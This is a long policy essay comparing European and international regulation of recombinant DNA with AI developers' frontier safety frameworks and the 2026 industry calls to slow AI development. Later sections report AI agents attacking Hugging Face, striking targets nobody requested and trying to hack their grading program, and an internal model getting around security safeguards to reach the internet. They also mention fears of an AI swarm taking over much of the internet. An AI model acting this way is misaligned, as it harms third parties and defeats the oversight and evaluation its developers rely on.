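- A laboratory had to notify a national authority before starting any recombinant DNA work, including work with recombinant material that it had obtained from somebody else.
- For everything except low-risk work, it also had to wait for permission. The authority had ninety days to decide and could later revoke its permission.
- Each country would sort experiments into risk categories and choose the containment for each category.
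- The Community would review the directive at least every two years.

The third provision undercut the Commission's first argument. Under the directive, a French and a Dutch laboratory would both have needed permission for the same experiment, but their authorities could still have required different precautions.

The draft resembled Britain's system more than any other country's, but even Britain would have had to change its law, which required notification but not permission and did not cover the later use of recombinant organisms. The draft was also already out of date there, because GMAG was about to adopt Sydney Brenner's new way of estimating risk.

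### Who opposed it

A House of Lords committee examined the draft and found it too restrictive for such a fast-moving field. It wanted a non-binding recommendation instead, and the British government agreed. The Confederation of British Industry supported international harmonisation but objected that this version would bind only the Community's members, while American, Swiss and Japanese firms could continue under lighter rules. The Confederation also thought the promise of regular revision was lip service. The two-year review was slow compared with the NIH's quarterly amendments.

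According to Hansard, Lord Avebury told the House of Lords in April 1980 that multinational companies could easily move their research and would go where the rules were least onerous. Eric Ashby argued that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and had behaved responsibly ever since "without dictation from Governments". He added that EMBO and the ESF covered countries outside the Community, such as Switzerland. This was a good reason not to rely on the Community alone, but neither organisation could compel a company to do anything.

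The ESF, France and Denmark also opposed the draft.

Britain's Trades Union Congress welcomed the directive and wanted similar rules beyond the Community. It also suggested that laboratory workers carry a card saying they worked with recombinant DNA, in case they fell ill after an accident. The Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other interests in the Community, unanimously favoured a directive but thought notification without prior permission would generally be enough. This left room for a compromise, with compulsory reporting but no ninety-day wait, which the Commission did not take up.

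In March 1979 the draft was with the committee of permanent representatives, the officials who prepare ministers' meetings (Hansard, 1979). More than a year later it had still not reached the ministers.

### Registration instead of permission

On 28 July 1980 the European Commission gave up the draft directive. Its *Draft Council Recommendation concerning the registration of recombinant DNA (desoxyribonucleic acid) work* (1980) gave three reasons. Risk experiments in the United States and Europe had found no danger, nobody had reported an accidental infection anywhere in the world, and European researchers had followed their national committees' advice. The Commission had reached this view after consulting national experts and representatives of the ESF and EMBO, both of which had long preferred advice to law.

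The officials still wanted registration because no experiment had tested the long-term effects. A microorganism carrying foreign DNA might escape and establish itself, and a country would then need to know which laboratory it had come from. The recommendation's register was therefore meant to help trace accidents, whereas the directive's permit system was meant to prevent them.

Under the 1980 draft, a laboratory would send its authority the part of the experimental plan relevant to safety, a list of protective measures, and an account of the staff's training. The authority would file them, and authorised national experts could consult them. The laboratory could start without waiting for an answer.

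The Economic and Social Committee repeated in December 1981 that genetic research needed a binding directive. In the European Parliament's environment committee, Domenico Ceravolo, an Italian Communist, also proposed going back to a directive, but the committee rejected this by nine votes to eight. The full Parliament approved the recommendation in February 1982. A different committee vote would probably not have changed much, because the Parliament could give only an opinion and a directive needed the governments' unanimous agreement.

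The Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation of 30 June 1982 concerning the registration of work* (1982) said that each country needed a permanent inventory of such work, but described the risks as conjectural. It came almost five and a half years after the first Brussels meeting. In that time the NIH had gone from requiring its most secure laboratories for experiments that put random pieces of monkey DNA into K-12 bacteria to exempting those experiments completely.

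Britain was meanwhile loosening the notification rules that had served as a model. By early 1982, a British laboratory could report lower-risk experiments up to twelve months after starting them. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation of European states, included the same allowance in *Recommendation No. R (84) 16* (1984), which extended the Community's register to all the Council's members. Governments were to decide which experiments were hazardous enough to report, and to keep notifications confidential unless the laboratory agreed otherwise. Confidentiality protected trade secrets but made it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the register worked.

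The Council of Europe did consider a binding agreement on one part of the subject. In *Genetic engineering* (1982), its Parliamentary Assembly accepted that the laboratory risks were largely resolved and asked governments to relax their controls. It also wanted a European agreement on changing human genes, including those of future generations. In 1997 the Council opened for signature a convention on biomedicine that forbids interventions intended to alter the genes of a person's descendants. European governments were willing to negotiate a treaty on human genetics, a question of values that tests on K-12 could not settle.

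### The OECD's safety text of 1986

By the mid-1980s companies wanted to sell products made with recombinant organisms and to test some of the organisms outdoors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, asked government experts to work out common principles. It published them in 1986 as *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*, and that July its governing council recommended that members take them into account.

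For industrial production, the experts proposed a category for low-risk organisms, such as a harmless host with a long record of safe use in fermentation. Factories could grow these under ordinary good industrial practice, while other organisms needed containment matched to their risk. For releases into the environment, the experts advised judging each case separately and moving in steps from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then a small field trial, then wider use.

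The experts saw no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant DNA, which matched the American position. The text was not binding, but it brought the United States and Japan into a written agreement among governments, which neither EMBO nor the European Community could do. The agreement concerned industry and agriculture, where trade was at stake, much more than research.

### The directives of 1990

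The Commission returned to binding rules within months. According to biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide*, it announced the change in November 1986, and the Community used directives to bring national laws into line, particularly for the single market. Ministers adopted two directives on 23 April 1990. Directive 90/219 covered the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories. Directive 90/220 covered the deliberate release of any genetically modified organism, such as a crop, and the sale of products containing one.

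The politics had changed, although estimates of laboratory risk had not gone back up. Denmark had a strict law, West Germany was about to pass one, and companies faced different rules in each country, so governments now saw a common rule as a way to remove obstacles to trade. In 1980 they had seen it as a new burden. The Commission's environment department also led the work this time, instead of the research department that had written the 1978 draft.

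Under Directive 90/219, users had to sort microorganisms into a low-risk group and a group for everything else, and to separate small-scale research from larger or industrial operations. A laboratory notified the authority before its first use of a site and could normally begin after ninety days if the authority had not responded. For small experiments in the low-risk group, it then only had to keep records. Industrial work with the riskier group needed explicit consent, and the authority had ninety days to decide.

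| | Draft directive, 1978 | Recommendation, 1982 | Directive 90/219, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on member states | Yes, if adopted | No | Yes |
| Permission before starting | All but low-risk work | None | Industrial work with riskier organisms; a waiting period for new sites and some other work |
| Who set the containment | Each country | Each country | Common minimum, which countries could exceed |
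| Private laboratories | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Ministers adopted a binding rule more than eleven years after the Commission first proposed one, and it placed lighter requirements on ordinary research than the 1978 draft. In 1998 they replaced the two groups with four classes of work, each with a matching level of containment. Newer directives have since replaced both of the originals, 2009/41 for contained use and 2001/18 for release. Every member state of the European Union now has a scale in its law that closely resembles the four-step one the Asilomar organisers called interim.

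### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is the only worldwide treaty specifically about modified organisms. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it came into force in September 2003. More than 170 countries and the European Union have joined. It covers "living modified organisms", which have new combinations of genetic material made by modern biotechnology, and deals mainly with their movement between countries.

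The Protocol's strictest procedure applies to the first shipment of an organism intended for release, such as seed for planting. The exporting side must notify the importing country, which assesses the risk and can refuse. Grain for food, animal feed or processing follows a lighter procedure, under which countries share information through a public database. The Protocol does not cover shipments of human medicines if another international agreement or organisation deals with them.

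Organisms for contained use are exempt from the advance procedure if the importing country's own standards govern the work. For example, if a laboratory in Kyoto sends a modified strain of *E. coli* to one in Paris, the Protocol does not require France's prior consent. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim explain that the shipping papers must identify the bacteria as modified and give instructions for safe handling, storage, transport and use. French and European rules determine what kind of laboratory may open the package. The Protocol expressly leaves each country free to set those standards.

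The Protocol also contains a broader duty. Members must ensure that people develop, handle, transport, use and release modified organisms in ways that prevent or reduce risks to biological diversity, taking human health into account. Developing an organism usually happens in a laboratory, so the duty applies to research. Japan's 2003 law, which implemented the Protocol, covers laboratory containment as well as crops. But the Protocol prescribes no containment levels, and a government could satisfy the duty in many ways.

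The United States has not joined the Protocol, which is open only to members of the biodiversity convention. It signed the convention in 1993, but the Senate has never approved ratification. American officials still influenced the negotiations as observers, working with Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, which also exported farm produce. These countries resisted applying the full advance procedure to grain, and the lighter rules for grain were part of the compromise. American exporters must still meet the requirements of the countries they sell to.

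### In what sense there is no treaty

There is still no worldwide treaty on how to classify recombinant DNA experiments, what kind of laboratory they need, or whether a committee must review them first, but some international law does apply to the research. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits it for hostile purposes. The Cartagena Protocol imposes a general duty to limit the risks of living modified organisms and sets rules for shipping them. The WHO's International Health Regulations of 2005 require countries to report events that might become international health emergencies, whatever their source, which would include a serious laboratory escape. European Union members must also enforce common containment rules for genetically modified microorganisms.

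Beyond this, countries mostly share guidance. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim find that the main reference documents, which include the NIH Guidelines and the WHO's laboratory manual, usually sort organisms into up to four risk groups and match precautions to the risk. They note that some countries have written such texts into their own law. The United States belongs to the weapons convention and accepts the health regulations, but an American company that uses only its own money can still ignore the NIH's containment levels without breaking any international rule on containment.

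## AI developers' own safety rules and their spread

Companies do most of the research on the largest AI models and pay for it themselves, so nobody could control the work by attaching conditions to grants, as the NIH had done. The companies themselves wrote the detailed safety rules for these models that appeared in 2023. Before that, AI researchers had tried to copy the biologists more directly.

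### The 2017 principles and the 2023 letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a meeting at Asilomar. The meeting produced twenty-three voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues (Blue and Hogan 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*). Thousands of people have since signed them, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

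The institute kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of the attendees supported, which probably explains why many are vague. Blue and Hogan point to one that recommends a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers but does not define one. A laboratory could not use the list to find the precautions for a particular experiment. Two of the principles do deal with problems that came up again in 2026. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the other is that they should keep strict control over AI systems that improve themselves. California's legislature endorsed the whole list in a 2018 resolution that imposed no duties on anyone.

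The institute tried again with an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while experts wrote shared safety protocols. They said governments should impose the pause if the companies would not stop.

No major developer paused. Musk had signed the letter, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little about controlling dangerous ones. That is a fair objection to using a pause for experiments, but it is less convincing as an objection to writing protocols, which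 Anthropic did within six months of the letter without pausing.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The company loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on laboratory biosafety levels, which are closely related to the NIH's P1 to P4 containment levels.

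Most frameworks work in roughly the same way:

1. The developer chooses the severe harms it will watch for. These usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can do AI research by itself.
2. For each harm, it describes a threshold, meaning something a model would have to be able to do before the harm became much more likely.
3. It tests new models for that ability.
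4. If a model crosses the threshold, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer has to put the matching safeguards in place before releasing the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may have to do so before training any further.

Some of the safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. The rest protect its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied them could run the model without restrictions.

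Anthropic followed these steps when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. In one test, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, including automatic filters that screened conversations for weapons questions and tighter security around the model's weights.

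The decision was cautious, but Anthropic had written the threshold, designed the test and interpreted the score, and no outside body had the power to overrule it.

### How the frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had worked out the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. The field was small, and people moved between organizations. Anthropic's founders, for example, had come from OpenAI.

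Governments then helped spread developers' safety policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading developers to publish theirs. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. They promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

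*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The other eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had none and faced no penalty. No Chinese signatory was among the twelve, though the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework in July 2025.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks practices spread from one company to another, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

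This is plausible, since only a few thousand people have the skills these companies compete for. But the claim comes from a man describing his own company's good influence, and he offers no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. The Seoul promise also set a deadline, and several companies published only as it arrived, so government pressure probably mattered at least as much as recruiting.

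### What the laws took from the frameworks

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 adopted parts of the same approach. Quartz reported that Amodei cited the California and New York laws as early templates for the kind of transparency law he wanted.

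The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. The code's safety chapter is in effect a frontier safety framework that Commission officials can inspect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
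| Written framework | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission; a summary published where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

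In California, a company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it may change its rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The state can penalise it for breaking those rules or for misleading the public about whether it follows them, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real". The company may have had an innocent reason, since the statute requires particular items in a particular form. But the more ambitious promises ended up in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law was less likely to cover.

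The state laws do not let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model, but the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI accepted only its safety chapter. The Act's duties still apply to both companies, but a company that hasn't signed has to show some other way of meeting them.

### Anthropic loosens its pause pledge

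OpenAI had begun to loosen its safety framework by April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The AI policy newsletter Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

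Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped, and that often nobody could prove a model was either dangerous or safe. Finally, the federal government had shown little interest in requiring the same of every developer. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk and a plan of safety goals.

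The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time of the new commitment, the company was closer to the point where the old promise might hold it back. Basing the new commitment on this argument also makes it very hard to trigger, because no company has a significant lead in a close race, which is when a company is most likely to hurry.

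The risk reports are useful because they give outsiders something specific to criticise. thezvi finds the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google revealing, and occasionally embarrassing for the companies. But he thinks a company determined to game such a report could do so.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the phrase and linked to the letter's website in an essay he published on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote.

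Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, because companies were using their models to build the next ones. The second was an attack that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

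He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. They would check that it kept its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
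- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan, and that Musk's did not commit xAI to anything. According to El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia*, the economist Paul Krugman thought that Altman and Musk might be adjusting to the likelihood that Democrats would soon control Congress.

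OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company decided for itself what to stop and for how long, and later said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

Both companies continued to release models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both companies said they intended to moderate the pace of such work, not end it.

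### The White House accord and the talks with China

The governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but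 it includes Meta and xAI, which had been slower than Anthropic to make such commitments.

Four days earlier the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a session due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control.

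Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The incident channel is therefore the most practical result so far. It may help after an accident, but neither country has accepted a limit on how it trains or tests models.

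### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's thresholds

By the end of November, Anthropic had started to act on its promises. Six METR researchers had been working with Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi thinks the evaluators' access at Anthropic and OpenAI has been less than the companies promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

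On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than a hundred others, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

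In February, Anthropic had stopped promising pauses of this kind. This one came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, and Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its security is good enough to begin.

Anthropic is also trying out a fourteen-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the company may still use the model for safety and security research in that time, once it has judged internal use to be safe. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build its successor.

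Amodei wants a law to require a wait of sixty to ninety days, so the company's own version is less than a quarter of the shortest period he thinks necessary. The difference makes sense if rivals don't wait at all, but it also shows how far a company will go alone. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, sets out the other things he asked Congress for:

- risk assessments before a company trains or deploys a powerful model, including use inside the company;
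- testing and audits by government-approved bodies, which could lead to a ban on a dangerous model;
- independent evaluators inside each company;
- a bar on training or deploying more capable models until they meet matching safety standards.

These are mostly the contents of a frontier safety framework, but officials make the decisions that the company now makes. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

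The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain for the model as a choice among four equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

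OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A single perplexity score is attractive because rivals could compare themselves without revealing much, and OpenAI says it will publish its own progress. But the score depends on which text the developer uses and how the model splits that text into pieces, so companies would first have to agree on a common test. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they write malicious software. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

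Leaders at Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. His suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can afford auditors more easily than a challenger can. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would be among the first to bear the cost.

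Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects to change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Some Democrats want much more than Amodei does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

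## Arguments over the precedent for AI

When AI executives began calling for a slower pace in 2026, journalists and policy writers revisited the example of the biologists who paused their own work in 1974. These writers mostly agree about what the biologists did, but disagree about why it worked and whether it would have worked if the experiments had been as dangerous as people feared.

### The case for following the biologists

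Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that the conference had begun "an exceptional era" for science and for public discussion of science policy. Blue and Hogan report that Berg credited the conference's success to participants limiting themselves to plausible risks that technical experts could address.

The broader argument is that the people developing a technology usually notice its dangers first, and can act in weeks while a legislature takes years. If they sort the work by hazard, most of it can continue, and they can change the precautions as they learn more. Biologists did this and still built an industry. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Asilomar to argue that countries need not give up safety rules to win a technological race. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) adds that compliance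 was easier because companies had already adopted good practice when the NIH Guidelines arrived, but there was hardly any gene-splicing industry in 1976. The point fits Europe's 1990 directives better, because by then companies had followed similar guidelines for a decade.

In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, a story for NPR's Planet Money, Fountain (2026) describes the AI race as a collective action problem in which no company wants to slow down unless they all do. Fountain says biologists solved a similar problem at Asilomar.

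Whether their solution would work for AI depends on what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would stop. The figures below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| Type of company | Its choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a shared slowdown | Slow | 4 | 1 |
| | Race | 3 | 2 |
| Prefers to race alone | Slow | 3 | 1 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |

A company that prefers a shared slowdown should slow if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that its rival will too. A conference, a public promise or an outside evaluator might give it that confidence. A company that prefers to race alone does better by racing whatever its rival does, so promises won't change its choice. It would slow only if racing carried a penalty of more than one point.

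The second situation is the prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fountain's description fits the first situation better. Biologists in 1974 were probably in the first situation too, since the pause was short and a scientist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results. AI executives say they would slow down if others did, but nobody has yet seen what they would do if all their rivals stopped.

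### Checking the story in 2015

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examined the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. She wanted to know whether it resembled work on AI safety in the ways that make such work look unlikely to succeed. She chose six:

- the problem is new;
- few leading scientists are worried;
- the prediction is complicated;
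- the solutions are useful for little else;
- there is not much feedback on whether they are working;
- people have to act fifteen years or more before the danger arrives.

Asilomar was a fairly good match for AI in the novelty of the problem, the complexity of the prediction, the narrowness of the solutions and the lack of feedback. It differed in that many leading biologists backed the precautions and the dangers they worried about were immediate. David Baltimore recalled that participants spent little time on hazards five or more years away because they were fully occupied with what was already possible.

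Both of those differences have since shrunk. When Grace wrote, AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk, and most of that work concerned a distant future. By September 2026 the heads of leading developers were calling for a slower pace, and Dario Amodei feared a catastrophe within a year. The precedent now fits AI better on her six tests than it did in 2015. But money was not one of the tests. She does report that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because the field is larger, competition is fiercer and commercial pressure is greater.

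Grace found that the biologists achieved nearly all their immediate aims. They paused, held the conference, agreed on rules and got people to follow them. She accepts that everybody observed the pause, which the evidence doesn't quite support. Their larger aim was to avert a danger that she concludes was probably close to non-existent.

She also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, a bias that matters for any system of self-assessment. Berg, Singer and James Watson all noticed it. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object to the monkey-virus experiment, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if the work had been his own. An AI developer that writes its own thresholds and assesses its own model has the same temptation, and far more money depends on the result.

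### Conditions that AI lacks

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. He thinks the 1974 pause succeeded because the researchers were a small community with shared norms, agreed that the risks were worth taking seriously, and kept to technical questions. He expects a moratorium on AI research to fail without similar agreement about the risks, and cites the 2023 open letter, which many of its signatories ignored.

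His best evidence comes from biology. By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise gene-editing tool that made it possible to change the DNA of human embryos and so of their descendants. Scientists quickly called for a moratorium on such edits. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. He had broken Chinese ministries' rules and was later sentenced to three years in prison. When some scientists then proposed a global moratorium, many leading researchers called it unnecessary and unhelpful.

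These scientists knew the Asilomar story well, and Berg had helped organise a meeting on embryo editing in 2015, but they could not repeat Asilomar. Vermeer points out that many more people had a stake in the question, commercial interests were larger, and the argument was partly about ethics.

He conceded that a serious incident might create agreement on AI. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents partly tested that idea. Within two months, several rival executives had endorsed a slower pace, including Amodei, who still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. But the pauses that followed lasted only weeks, and the companies still disagreed about what to limit. People seem to have accepted that there was a problem sooner than they accepted any particular remedy.

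Vermeer also suggests that the approach to genetic engineering might suit dangerous AI that is cheap to build, and that nuclear controls might suit dangerous AI that needs huge resources and depends on physical equipment governments can monitor. The most advanced models of 2026 are much closer to the nuclear description, so on his scheme Asilomar is the wrong precedent for the companies people most often apply it to.

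### The pause on mirror life

The most recent test of a voluntary pause also comes from biology. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but nature uses only one of them. DNA is built from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might not work against it. It could therefore spread even if it made no toxin.

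In December 2024 a group of scientists urged their colleagues in *Science* never to make mirror organisms. The paper's lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US government grant for research on mirror cells. Matthan, a technology lawyer, wrote in Mint in May 2026 that the moratorium had held so far. Supporters had met again in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute, and planned another meeting in Singapore.

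Matthan thinks the moratorium held because it met five conditions, and that AI fails all of them:

| Condition | Mirror life | AI, according to Matthan |
|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that nobody could contain the harm | Yes | No; most developers think they can |
| No commercial money has gone into the dangerous capability | Yes | No; tens of billions of dollars by 2023 |
| The community is small enough to coordinate | Yes | No; it is large, multinational and divided |
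| No state has staked its position on getting there first | Yes | No; the United States and China both have |
| The pioneers will give up their own work | Yes | No; company founders pressed on |

He may be too strict in treating all five as necessary. The biologists of 1974 kept to their pause without agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable, and their whole solution was containment. Agreement that nobody could contain the harm probably matters more for a permanent ban than for a few months' pause. The pioneers have also changed their position since he wrote, and Amodei and Sam Altman now say they want limits on their own companies.

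The mirror-life pause had lasted seventeen months by the time of Matthan's essay, more than twice as long as the pause of 1974 and 1975. It was also much easier to keep, because nobody had made or was selling a mirror organism and researchers could use their skills on something else. Matthan does not explain how he knows that nobody is working on one. The NIH had a similar problem in 1975, when it relied on informal talk and published papers.

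His other objection is that a broad AI pause would slow biology, immunology and other sciences that use AI, whereas the world would lose little by giving up mirror life. This is a good argument against shutting AI systems down, but a weaker one against limiting the development of more capable systems. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could go on using today's models, and that businesses and researchers are far from exhausting their uses. Matthan suggests that a ban might work for a narrow capability, such as AI that designs organisms without human help.

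### Who chose the questions

Some critics object to Asilomar as a model, even if it made laboratories safer, because they think a small group of experts decided what everybody else would argue about. The organisers left out weapons and ethics, and treated gene-splicing as a problem of keeping bacteria in the laboratory. Questions about what the technology was for, or who would profit from it, then seemed off the subject.

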